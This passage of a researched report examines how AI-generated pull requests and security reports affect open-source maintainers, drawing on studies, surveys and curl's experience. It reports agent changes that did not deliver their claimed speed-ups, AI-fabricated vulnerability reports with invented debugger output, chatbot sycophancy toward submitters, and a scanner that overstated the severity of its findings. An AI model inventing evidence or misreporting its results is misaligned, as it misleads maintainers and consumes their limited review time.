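Merging doesn't prove that a change works either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make programs faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of those they had decided on. When the researchers ran 30 of the merged changes, 18 delivered the claimed speed-up, three delivered a smaller one, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample is small, but a reviewer can't confirm claims about speed by reading code.

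The researchers found that an agent's history in a project predicted acceptance much better than the content or tests of a particular change. Agents with a good record in the project had 70% of their pull requests merged, compared with 31% to 37% for those with a weak record or none. Maintainers may be relying on past work for evidence that a single pull request no longer provides. A project that welcomes agents may also give them more suitable tasks.

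### Time and attention in review

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests in 391 Java projects merged in a median of 0.6 hours, against 9.7 hours for human ones, although the agents' changes were larger. But the median project in this sample had three stars and three contributors, so people may well have been merging their own agents' work rather than reviewing a stranger's.

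In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger collection of public projects. Agents' pull requests merged several times faster than human ones and attracted less discussion. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work appears to get more independent review than human work if that developer is counted as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer is counted as the author.

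Developers also seem to have become more careful. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the level for pull requests by humans, about 14%. If this reflects a general change, reviewers now spend time on agents' pull requests that would previously have been merged without human review.

AI-written code may take longer to review once people examine it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This may be consistent with the finding of less discussion overall, since many agents' pull requests get no comments, while the ones that people examine may need more correction.

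Waiting times depend heavily on the size of the pull request. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. They also had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 61 to 96 for the others.

Reviewers may be giving each pull request less attention, whether or not it shows traces of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and found that regular contributors were submitting more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024, with a median increase of 183%. Comments per pull request had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level where the work showed traces of AI, and to 46% where it did not, even though people still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. Fewer comments could also mean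 cleaner code or comments made elsewhere, so this isn't a direct measure of careless review.

### Code quality after AI adoption

Maintainers reject most slop, so it never enters a project's code. Studies of merged code can show whether accepted AI-assisted work causes problems later, but they can't measure the effort maintainers spend rejecting slop.

Some studies follow projects that adopt an AI tool and compare them with projects that have not. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. According to a summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), development sped up only briefly, while two signs of lower quality persisted: warnings from static analysis (software that scans code for suspicious patterns) rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 41%.

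*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied a similar method to coding agents. In projects where an agent was the first AI tool, commits rose by 36% and added lines of code rose by 77%. In projects where developers already used an AI editor, neither changed measurably, but code complexity still rose by 43%, compared with 35% in the first group.

These are among the strongest results on quality, because the studies compare changes over time and include other projects as a control. But a static-analysis warning doesn't necessarily mean that the code has a bug. In the study by He and colleagues, most of the new warnings concerned style and maintainability, though warnings about security and other serious faults also increased. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) cites evidence that about a third of static-analysis warnings have no link to problems in a program's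 larger structure.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined individual changes instead of whole projects, using 302,600 commits that carried the mark of an AI tool. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the tracked problems remained in the latest version. About nine in ten problems were code smells rather than errors or security flaws. Without equivalent rates for human commits, these numbers can't show whether AI did worse.

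AI looks better in direct comparisons with human work. Kraishan measured how often developers reverted, or undid, a merged change within 90 days. They reverted 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, and the rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people and found that the agents' work was no more likely to introduce bugs, and sometimes less likely. Agents may have had easier tasks in both studies.

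### Disagreement over rework

Researchers have also tracked lines of code to see how soon somebody changes them. Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by people lasted longer than lines written by any agent they studied. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that people and agents replaced both kinds of line at a similar rate, but that agents' lines needed more corrections.

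Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how far conclusions about how long agent code lasts depend on the method. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that developers supervise closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, whether the code outlasted human code depended on the statistical method.

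One commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, and researchers who count each line as an independent event become far too sure of their results. When lines were counted that way, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 did, which was no more than random relabelling produced. They also re-ran five published designs on their own data, and a single choice of method changed the result of each.

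The evidence on rework therefore doesn't support a general claim that merged AI-written code needs replacing sooner. There is better evidence that code becomes more complex after AI adoption. Code could become more complex without being replaced sooner, since developers may leave convoluted code alone because it is hard to change. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the later changes to agents' lines, however they counted.

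### Small averages and overwhelmed projects

Timing partly explains the apparent conflict between the modest averages from Afroz and colleagues and maintainers' reports of a flood. Afroz and colleagues' data end in December 2025, whereas about nine in ten of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found date from 2026. An average for 2025 can't show whether projects were overwhelmed in spring 2026.

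An average also doesn't show how unevenly the extra work is spread across projects. If all 25 extra pull requests a week from one-time contributors went to a single project, and each took 45 minutes to review as in the earlier invented example, that project would need almost 19 more hours of review a week. The other 293 projects would have no extra work, but the average across all 294 would be the same as if the work had been spread evenly.

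Real submissions are less concentrated than that, but the flagged ones are also skewed toward certain projects. Transformers received about a hundred times as many flagged submissions as the median affected project. A well-known project with many issues open to newcomers is an obvious target for someone who wants a visible contribution, and a coding agent can work through those issues quickly.

The number of submissions also doesn't fully measure overload. A company with paid reviewers may be able to handle 180 more pull requests a week from its own staff, while ten from strangers could take up a volunteer's only free evening. Neither Afroz and colleagues nor Raskin and colleagues measured reviewers' hours, so their figures can't show how many projects are overloaded.

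## What surveys and online discussions report

Researchers have used surveys and online discussions to study what GitHub doesn't record, such as how many evenings maintainers spend on review and whether they are thinking of quitting. The results depend on who replies or posts, and on what they mean by slop.

### The estimate that a quarter of pull requests are slop

In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, describes a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, sponsored the survey. Respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were AI slop. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%.

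These figures are respondents' estimates, not counts of pull requests. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, points out that the 25% figure comes from 111 respondents. About a quarter of projects had no way of verifying AI-assisted contributions, so some respondents may have had little to base an estimate on. The foundation's page for the report nevertheless states as a finding that one in four incoming pull requests are slop.

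It is also unclear what respondents were estimating. Hilary Carter (2026), who leads the foundation's research, refers to low-quality AI-generated submissions. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, refers to submissions that are low quality or AI-generated. The second category is much larger because it also includes good AI-written code and bad code written by people.

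If the foundation simply averaged the answers, a quiet project counted as much as a busy one, so the result isn't the share of all pull requests that are slop. Suppose one project receives 10 pull requests a week, 10% of them slop, and another receives 190, 40% of them slop. The average of the two estimates is 25%, but 77 of the 200 pull requests, or 38.5%, are slop. Since respondents from large projects gave higher estimates, giving busy projects more weight would probably raise the foundation's figure.

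The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters and social media, and through partners' channels, including Red Hat's. It invited people whether or not they used AI, and told them the survey would take 15 to 20 minutes. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, may have been more willing to spend that time.

### Burnout in large projects

Among maintainers of large projects, 69% said contributions had increased and 64% said reviews now took longer. Among all maintainers, 59% said contributions had increased. Carter describes submissions that look clean at first but lack coherence, proper testing or an understanding of the project's design.

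The survey defined a project's size by its number of contributors, so large projects were not necessarily better able to share out the extra work. A project with 200 occasional contributors may have only two or three people who can approve their work.

Among maintainers of large projects, burnout was the most common concern (63%), just ahead of the quality of contributions (60%). In smaller projects, quality was still the most common concern. The order in large projects could easily be due to chance, because a three-point gap would amount to only seven people even if all 234 respondents had maintained large projects. The share of these maintainers worried about burnout, well over half, is more useful than the ranking.

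According to Zorz, six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. About one in five never mentioned that they had used AI. Some respondents may have exaggerated their diligence, but the answers could also be honest. The survey may have reached far more people who receive slop than people who send it, because someone who sends patches to dozens of unfamiliar projects probably doesn't read the Linux Foundation's newsletter.

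### Developers' trust in AI output

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has run a much larger annual survey since before AI coding tools existed. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Opinions of the tools became less favourable over the same period. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) give the figures for trust in the accuracy of AI output.

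| Year | Favourable to AI tools | Unfavourable | Trust accuracy | Distrust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.0% | 6.4% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 59.7% | 20.4% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | 62.0% | 21.5% | Different answers offered | Different answers offered |

Stack Overflow cautions, when discussing students' answers, that it added a neutral option to the trust question in 2025. The new option could explain a fall in trust, but not a rise in distrust from 31% to 46%. Among students, who include many of the newcomers to open source, AI use also rose in a year, from 63.0% to 73.3%, while favourable opinions fell from 72.2% to 52.8%.

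For 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses and replaced the scale of trust with a choice of situations. About 14,300 people answered this question:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
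| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 figures for trust in AI output are not comparable, although it reported a "huge increase" from 31% of respondents to 87%. The 87% who had some trust includes everyone who chose one of the four answers that begin with "I trust it". One of these was "when I can easily verify", which a developer who distrusted AI output in 2025 could choose in 2026 without having changed their mind. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%. The share of respondents with a favourable opinion is a better guide to the trend, and it rose about two points after falling twelve.

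Even a two-point change may reflect a different mix of respondents. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The 2026 survey had over a third fewer respondents than the 2025 survey, which had more than 49,000. The share who worked alone rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are helping people start businesses on their own, but the survey may just have reached more people who work alone. It may also miss some of the heaviest AI users if they now visit the site less. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited it less for simple questions.

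Almost half of the respondents trust AI output only when they can easily check it, but code that is easy to check can still mislead. The students in Wen and colleagues' study ran their own tests on wrong programs and accepted nearly half of the programs. The developers surveyed were also answering about output from their own tools, whereas a maintainer has to decide whether to trust a stranger who used one. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 13% of maintainers said AI had improved trust in their community and 53% said it had not. The 53% presumably includes people who saw no change, so it doesn't show that trust has fallen.

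### Complaints on Reddit and Hacker News

For *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes and colleagues read discussions that developers had started themselves, which can cover topics that survey researchers didn't think to ask about. In late September 2025, they searched three Reddit programming forums and Hacker News for the exact phrase "ai slop". They kept discussions with at least one vote and one comment, then dropped a thread about successful uses of AI because it didn't treat slop as a problem. This left 1,154 posts.

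The researchers labelled the posts by topic, using 15 codes. They linked related codes by hand, and an algorithm divided the resulting network into three clusters. The clusters therefore reflect how the researchers thought the topics were connected, not which topics people tended to raise together.

**Review friction** covers the work and suspicion that AI-generated code creates. Reviewers complained of being the first person to look at the code. Some felt they had become unpaid prompt writers because the contributor passed their comments straight to a model. Reviewers treated emojis in code comments, step-by-step explanations and odd characters as signs of AI, but one admitted that when a comment seemed AI-generated, "I just can't prove it".

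**Quality degradation** covers damage to software, documentation and skills. In one pull request, an AI tool had made the program skip most of its user permission checks. A designer had used AI to build a whole web application, and the freelancer hired to repair it deleted more than 90 of its 100 files. Developers also found tutorials that left out necessary code or referred to things that didn't exist. One developer partly blamed companies that had laid off the people who maintained such material, so AI may not be the only cause.

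**Forces and consequences** covers why people produce slop and how it affects working life. Some developers enjoyed writing code and resented that the hour AI saved them on it went to cleanup, which they did not enjoy. Others described fake profiles and CVs from job applicants. One developer had hidden details on LinkedIn after impostors copied them. A few expected to make money by charging to fix slop.

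The code that Baltes and colleagues applied most often was for the incentives and pressures behind slop (256 posts). The limitations of AI tools came second (227), then ways to reduce slop (226) and sarcasm (155). The burden on reviewers, which dominates research on the subject, came up less often than any of these. The posts come from only 12 Reddit threads and three pages of Hacker News search results, so a single long argument can change the ranking, and Baltes and colleagues don't apply the counts to developers in general.

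The search phrase also makes the posts unrepresentative. People who use the phrase "AI slop" have usually already decided that there is a problem, while someone pleased with an AI-written patch has no reason to use it. The posts also predate the current models and the surge in flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found in 2026.

### An AI model as research assistant

Baltes and colleagues used Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, in their own analysis. One researcher first read five of the documents and proposed 40 codes, which the team merged into eight. Claude Code then helped a second researcher revise the list over ten rounds and assigned the final 15 codes to the posts. The first researcher checked every assignment in four rounds and made 234 changes. The final total was 1,603 assignments.

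Checking every label is more thorough than the usual practice of checking a sample. But someone who sees a model's label first may accept one they would not have chosen themselves, much as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment kept most of the issues that GPT-4 raised. The team could have measured this by having a person code some of the posts without seeing Claude's labels. Other researchers could do this with the published data.

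### Workslop inside companies

Some of the complaints came from employees who could not refuse the material. At one company, executives ran parts of the code through AI tools and pasted the response as their answer to every technical problem. This resembles the unproductive AI-generated office work that Niederhoffer and colleagues called "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025.

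A company pays for both the sender's and the recipient's time, so it has a reason to stop workslop if it notices the cost. A stranger's patch to an open-source project costs the stranger's employer nothing. But a maintainer can close a pull request without explanation, while an engineer may have to write a polite, detailed answer to an executive who spent a minute on the question.

### What mentors lose

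Afroz and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts before they analysed repository data. They used 12 blog posts, 24 threads from Reddit's open-source forum, and 13 threads from a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers in many different projects. They grouped the complaints into six themes and counted the passages that mentioned each:

| Theme | Reddit | Blogs | Mentors' list |
|---|---|---|---|
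| Too many submissions | 16 | 20 | 41 |
| Plausible but poor submissions | 11 | 7 | 17 |
| People who contribute once and leave | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Rewards for visible activity | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Exhausted maintainers and mentors | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Projects closing themselves to outsiders | 7 | 15 | 11 |

The mailing list is the most valuable of the three sources. The researchers found the blog posts and Reddit threads with search terms such as "low-quality contributions", which favour complaints, but they read five years of the mailing list in full. On the list, mentors were also writing to colleagues about their own work. They wrote mostly about volume and quality, and hardly mentioned the incentives that bloggers and Reddit users blamed.

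In their more elaborate examples, one newcomer supplied AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist, and another opened a nonsensical issue and then a pull request to "fix" it, which broke the project by deleting large blocks of code. One organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, and another had stopped assigning issues altogether. Several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout.

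Mentors also described losing a way to see what newcomers misunderstand, a problem that would remain even if the number of submissions fell. For example, a newcomer might change a setting in a file that the program reads only when it starts, then wonder why nothing happens. A mentor who sees this mistake can explain how the program loads its settings. If a model wrote the patch, its mistakes may not reflect the newcomer's understanding, and even a correct patch may come from a newcomer who understands none of it. One mentor wrote that "these gaps are smeared by LLM". Another had enjoyed reviewing flawed first attempts because they were a real effort to learn, and now felt like an unpaid checker of a machine's work.

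This matters because mentoring a newcomer rarely saves as much time as it takes on the first patch. In an invented example, a mentor spends three hours on each newcomer, and a newcomer who becomes a regular contributor saves the project 60 hours. If one in ten stays, the project saves an average of six hours per newcomer. If AI use means that only one in thirty learns enough to stay, the average falls to two hours, which is less than the mentor spends, even if every patch is good enough to merge.

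*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes maintainers raising the same concern in person at the EuroPython conference, where fifteen of them talked for more than two hours and kept returning to the loss of human connection. In the Linux Foundation's survey, more maintainers said that new contributors now needed more mentoring than said they needed less.

### Reported benefits and measured effects

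In the same survey, most maintainers (71%) said AI made it easier for newcomers to start contributing. This is compatible with the repository evidence that newcomers' pull requests have become less likely to be merged, because AI can help someone produce a first patch that the project doesn't want.

Respondents also estimated that AI cut the time they spent writing code by 52% on average, and their review time by more than 40%. However, 21% said that AI made the work slower on the most complex tasks. Self-reported savings may be unreliable, since the developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

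The 40% saving on review and the 64% of large-project maintainers who said reviews took longer could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. If AI cuts the work in each review by 40% but the number of submissions doubles, the total work rises by 20% and contributors wait longer for an answer. The savings may also have gone to people reviewing colleagues' code, while maintainers of large projects were reviewing strangers' patches. Three in four maintainers said they already used AI to help vet contributions, so many of those who reported longer reviews presumably had this help.

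The 59% of maintainers who answered "yes" reported an increase in contributions, and the records also show one. But a "yes" doesn't show how large the increase was or how much of it AI caused. Kibana's pull requests had already grown by 20% in 2024, the year before the surge that Afroz and colleagues tried to measure.

The measurements support complaints about code quality less clearly. Developers on Reddit and Hacker News warned that AI builds up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. One likely symptom is higher code churn, meaning that developers add, change or delete more code over time. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no general increase in churn across 151 projects whose developers had acknowledged using AI. But other researchers found that code became more complex after projects adopted AI tools, so the developers may have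 been right about the debt even if it had not yet led to more rewriting.

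## AI-written security reports: curl and the Linux kernel

Daniel Stenberg has published figures on curl's security reports for years in blog posts, talks and weekly emails. These figures give a running account, whereas surveys record what maintainers thought when asked. Many of the figures are rounded, and Stenberg and his team decide what counts as slop or as a vulnerability. But the team tries to publish every report after dealing with it, including the false ones, so outsiders can examine the evidence.

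### The first invented vulnerabilities

curl received plenty of bad reports before chatbots. In the two years to March 2022, 129 reports arrived and the team confirmed 17 of them (13%), as Stenberg wrote in *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022). The team could dismiss most of the others fairly quickly.

In January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg described two reports that showed signs of AI. Both came through HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties. One sender claimed that details of an unpublished curl flaw had leaked, and mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which made the report easy to dismiss. The other sender claimed to have found a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it. This report was well written and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in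 19 minutes without finding the fault, then questioned the sender for hours before closing the report. He concluded that "better crap is worse", because a polished false report takes longer to rule out.

### A crash that never happened

Stenberg's favourite example arrived on May 4, 2025. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), a HackerOne user claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two streams of data depend on each other. The server might then be able to run its own code on the victim's computer. The report contained everything a maintainer would hope for:

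- a modified test server that would send the harmful data
- a script that ran curl against the server
- output from GDB, a debugger (a program for inspecting other programs as they run), that showed curl crashing in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`
- the contents of one of the processor's registers, which held the letter A eight times over

The last detail was clever because the test server sent long runs of the letter A. Finding them in a register would suggest that an attacker's data had reached a sensitive place.

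But the function does not exist. GDB can't show a crash inside a function that isn't there, so the debugger output and register contents must have been made up too. Stenberg confirmed in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October 2026 talk, that the crash does not happen and that nothing in the report was real.

Searching for the function's name would have exposed the report within minutes, but someone who started by building the modified server could have lost most of a day. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of his talk at the FOSDEM conference. Two smaller clues were the blank "Prepared by" line and the version identifiers in the server patch, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look like placeholders.

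Questioning the senders of such reports seldom helped. Stenberg told the conference that they typically apologized, agreed that he was right, and carried on, so he was talking to a chatbot through a human. This kind of sycophancy adds to the reviewer's work. He also believed that many senders sincerely thought they had found something, as they would if a model had agreed with them. But nobody else saw their conversations with the model, so this doesn't show that sycophancy caused the reports.

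### The falling share of valid reports

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. At FOSDEM in February 2026, he said that one report in six used to be real, but that this had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

These figures don't quite agree. One in six is 17%, but his earlier counts give 13% for the two years to March 2022 and 15% for the bounty up to January 2024 (64 of 415 reports). One in 30 is about 3%, which could mean that the share had fallen further since July or could just be a loose estimate. The 5% is also imprecise, because at two reports a week only about 54 would have arrived by early July, and 5% of 54 is two or three vulnerabilities. Still, by any of these figures, the share of valid reports fell by more than half.

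The slop that Stenberg recognised can't account for this fall. If 20 of 100 reports are slop and 5 are genuine, removing the slop raises the genuine share only to about 6%. Getting back to 15% would mean removing 67 reports. Stenberg suspected AI in many of the other bad reports but couldn't prove it, and called them "human slop". Some may have come from people hoping for a reward.

Each report took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the week before Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote about the problem, and some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

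### Good findings from the same technology

AI tools were also finding real bugs in curl during the same months. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a January 2026 article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. At FOSDEM he described over 100 bugs that AI tools had found after strict compiler settings, automated testing and security audits had missed them. For example, the tools detected comments that contradicted the code beneath them, and wrong assumptions in curl's code about what another library would return.

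In his weekly email of December 13, 2025, Stenberg counted six new security reports, of which two were clearly slop and one was a real problem. People using AI-powered tools had reported all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. But results varied widely between tools. The systems entered in AIxCC, a competition in automated bug-finding, had not found any real problems in curl.

Stenberg thought the difference came from the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for a vulnerability and forwards the answer unchecked sends nonsense, but a skilled person with a good tool can find things nobody else has found.

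### The end of the bounty

curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg blamed the larger sum for the number of senders who labelled their findings critical. He had already tried milder remedies. When he added a question about AI use to the submission form, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough.

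Bounty payments stopped at the end of January 2026, and curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub on February 1. On February 4, Stenberg thought ending the bounty might not make much difference. In his February 12 email, he reported fewer submissions, though slop had already reached the new inbox. On February 25, he wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow had "dried out substantially".

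Stenberg wrote in the same post that the move to GitHub had been a mistake. The team couldn't publish invalid reports there, label them as slop or discuss them privately without the sender. It began accepting reports through HackerOne again on March 1, still without paying for them. Stenberg wondered whether the return to HackerOne would bring back the slop.

### High-quality chaos

Reports came back in larger numbers than ever, but in April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%. A larger share than before also described ordinary bugs. In an email of April 18, he wrote that a report arrived every 20 hours on average.

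| Period | Reports | AI slop | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2022 | About 1.2 a week | – | 13% |
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 20% | About 5% |
| Around the end of the bounty | – | – | One in 20 or 30 |
| April 2026 | About 8.4 a week | "Not a problem anymore" | 15–16% |
| One week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | "Practically gone" | – |

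Stenberg also said that the 2026 rate was double that of 2025, which implies about four reports a week in 2025, not two. Both figures can be right if reports came much faster in the second half of 2025, which would fit the six he counted in one December week.

The team's confirmation rate rose, but so did the number of reports it had to reject. At the rates in the table, the team confirmed one vulnerability every ten weeks in early 2025 and rejected about 1.9 reports a week. In April 2026, it would have confirmed about 1.3 a week and rejected about seven. That is over three times as many reports to reject and thirteen times as many vulnerabilities to fix and announce.

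By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was used to 50-hour weeks, but he wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, according to his email of June 26. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, Stenberg wrote. It had registered 111 in the project's first 24 years.

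### Why an accurate report can take longer

A maintainer can reject a false report at the first claim that fails. The missing function was enough to reject the HTTP/3 report. When all the claims hold up, the maintainer still has to decide whether the bug gives an attacker anything useful, which is the hardest question. If it does, writing the patch is usually quick, but the team also has to work out when the fault entered the code, write a public advisory, and coordinate all this with the reporter. In his October slides, Stenberg put the work at "hours to days per issue" and wrote that better reports take more time.

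AI has made some of this easier, because reports now often come with working code that triggers the problem, which Stenberg notes people used to find very hard to produce. But the reports are still wordy, and many describe flaws that depend on combinations of settings no real program is likely to use. The team can't dismiss all such minor flaws, because a reporter can appeal to the organisation that runs the CVE system, the public register of vulnerabilities. If curl has refused to register a genuine flaw, someone else will.

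The slides include a cost estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking each for 30 minutes would cost about $128,000 in labour, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. The estimate assumes that somebody checks every finding. A company may decline to do that, but curl's team feels obliged to because its code runs on an estimated 30 billion installations.

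Some false reports take considerable work to dismiss, as the HTTP/3 example shows, and accurate reports have a benefit that false ones lack. But accurate reports can exhaust a small team sooner, because the team can't safely learn to dismiss them faster.

### A month without reports

curl closed its submission form from July 1 to August 3, 2026, and ignored security reports sent by email. Stenberg had announced this "summer of bliss" two weeks earlier in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The rules for organisations that issue CVE numbers require an answer within 72 hours in some critical cases, but no such case arose. Paying customers kept their support. At least three other projects, libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint, decided to take a break too, according to his email of June 20.

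Stenberg reported in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relief within days. They returned to neglected features, documentation and pull requests, and he called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He could not yet say whether it had helped attackers.

The pause gave the team a rest, but it may only have postponed the work. The release that covered July fixed nine vulnerabilities. The next release, on October 14, followed a much shorter cycle, and a week beforehand Stenberg wrote that it was set to fix 22. Reporters may have held some of these until the form reopened, or the number of reports may have kept increasing.

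One of the 22 was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released, and under very specific conditions could then run its own code. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects, and Stenberg praised the quality of the report. Like the fake report from 2025, it described memory corruption by a malicious web server and included a way to reproduce it, so a maintainer who had learned to discard such reports unread would have missed this vulnerability.

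### Minor flaws in public

In the week before October 24, curl received about ten security reports a day. The team decided that, from October 26, people should report low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues and only high and critical ones privately on HackerOne. Stenberg explained the reasons in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). More than 90% of submissions in recent years were clearly below high severity, so the change applies to nearly all of them.

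Stenberg did not expect each report to take less work, but he hoped more people would share the work by judging whether a report describes a vulnerability, writing advisories or checking fixes. Researchers with AI tools were already searching each newly announced fix for mistakes and for similar bugs nearby, and he wanted them to do so before the release instead of after it. But attackers also see the flaws sooner this way, and have longer to exploit them before users can install a fix. Stenberg accepted this only because the flaws are minor. He thought it unlikely that anyone would publish a serious flaw by mistake, since researchers almost never understate their findings.

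In his slides of October 6, Stenberg wrote that he had not seen AI slop in ordinary issues or pull requests. In his email of October 24, however, he described a steep rise over the past month in pull requests made with AI. Some contributors pasted in long generated explanations, and he suspected that they did not understand the changes their agents had made. curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. The limit does not stop many people from sending one each, but a contributor with two open must finish one before sending another.

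### Anthropic's scan of curl

One of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in OSS Scanner at the end of October. On November 5 an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low, and 23 further findings that Anthropic had classed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's initial verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
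|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

In the last case the scanner had the problem backwards. Its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it was warning about.

The scan was very good at finding faults but bad at identifying which were vulnerabilities. Of its 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing. Among ordinary reports earlier in 2026, the share was a little under 60%. That estimate adds the roughly 43% that described a bug but not a vulnerability to the 15% or 16% that were vulnerabilities in April. The scan reported all 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but the team judged that 40 were not.

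The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it would probably have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier. The 11% therefore doesn't show that AI reports had become worse since April. The proportions resemble those of two other AI-assisted reviews that year. A May scan with Anthropic's Mythos model led to a list of 35 findings but only one confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg released the list in July, according to his July 3 email. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, listed 22 issues, and the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability as of Stenberg's June 12 email.

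The scan also shows how much work remains after a mostly correct report. Stenberg filed the 45 findings as separate issues over several days to spare his colleagues. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong explanation and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on November 18. No user had complained about them, and Stenberg said he might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. But the same service had found the worst curl vulnerability in three years only weeks before, so a project that leaves the programme to avoid trivial findings might also miss a serious one.

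### Duplicates on the Linux kernel's list

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a private mailing list for security reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained that several people were separately reporting the same AI-found bugs there.

Duplicate reports are a different problem from slop, because every copy may be correct. If ten people report the same bug, the developers have to read all ten reports closely enough to see that they describe the same fault, and they get only one fix. Keeping the list private makes this worse, because people who can't see it can't check whether someone has already reported the bug.

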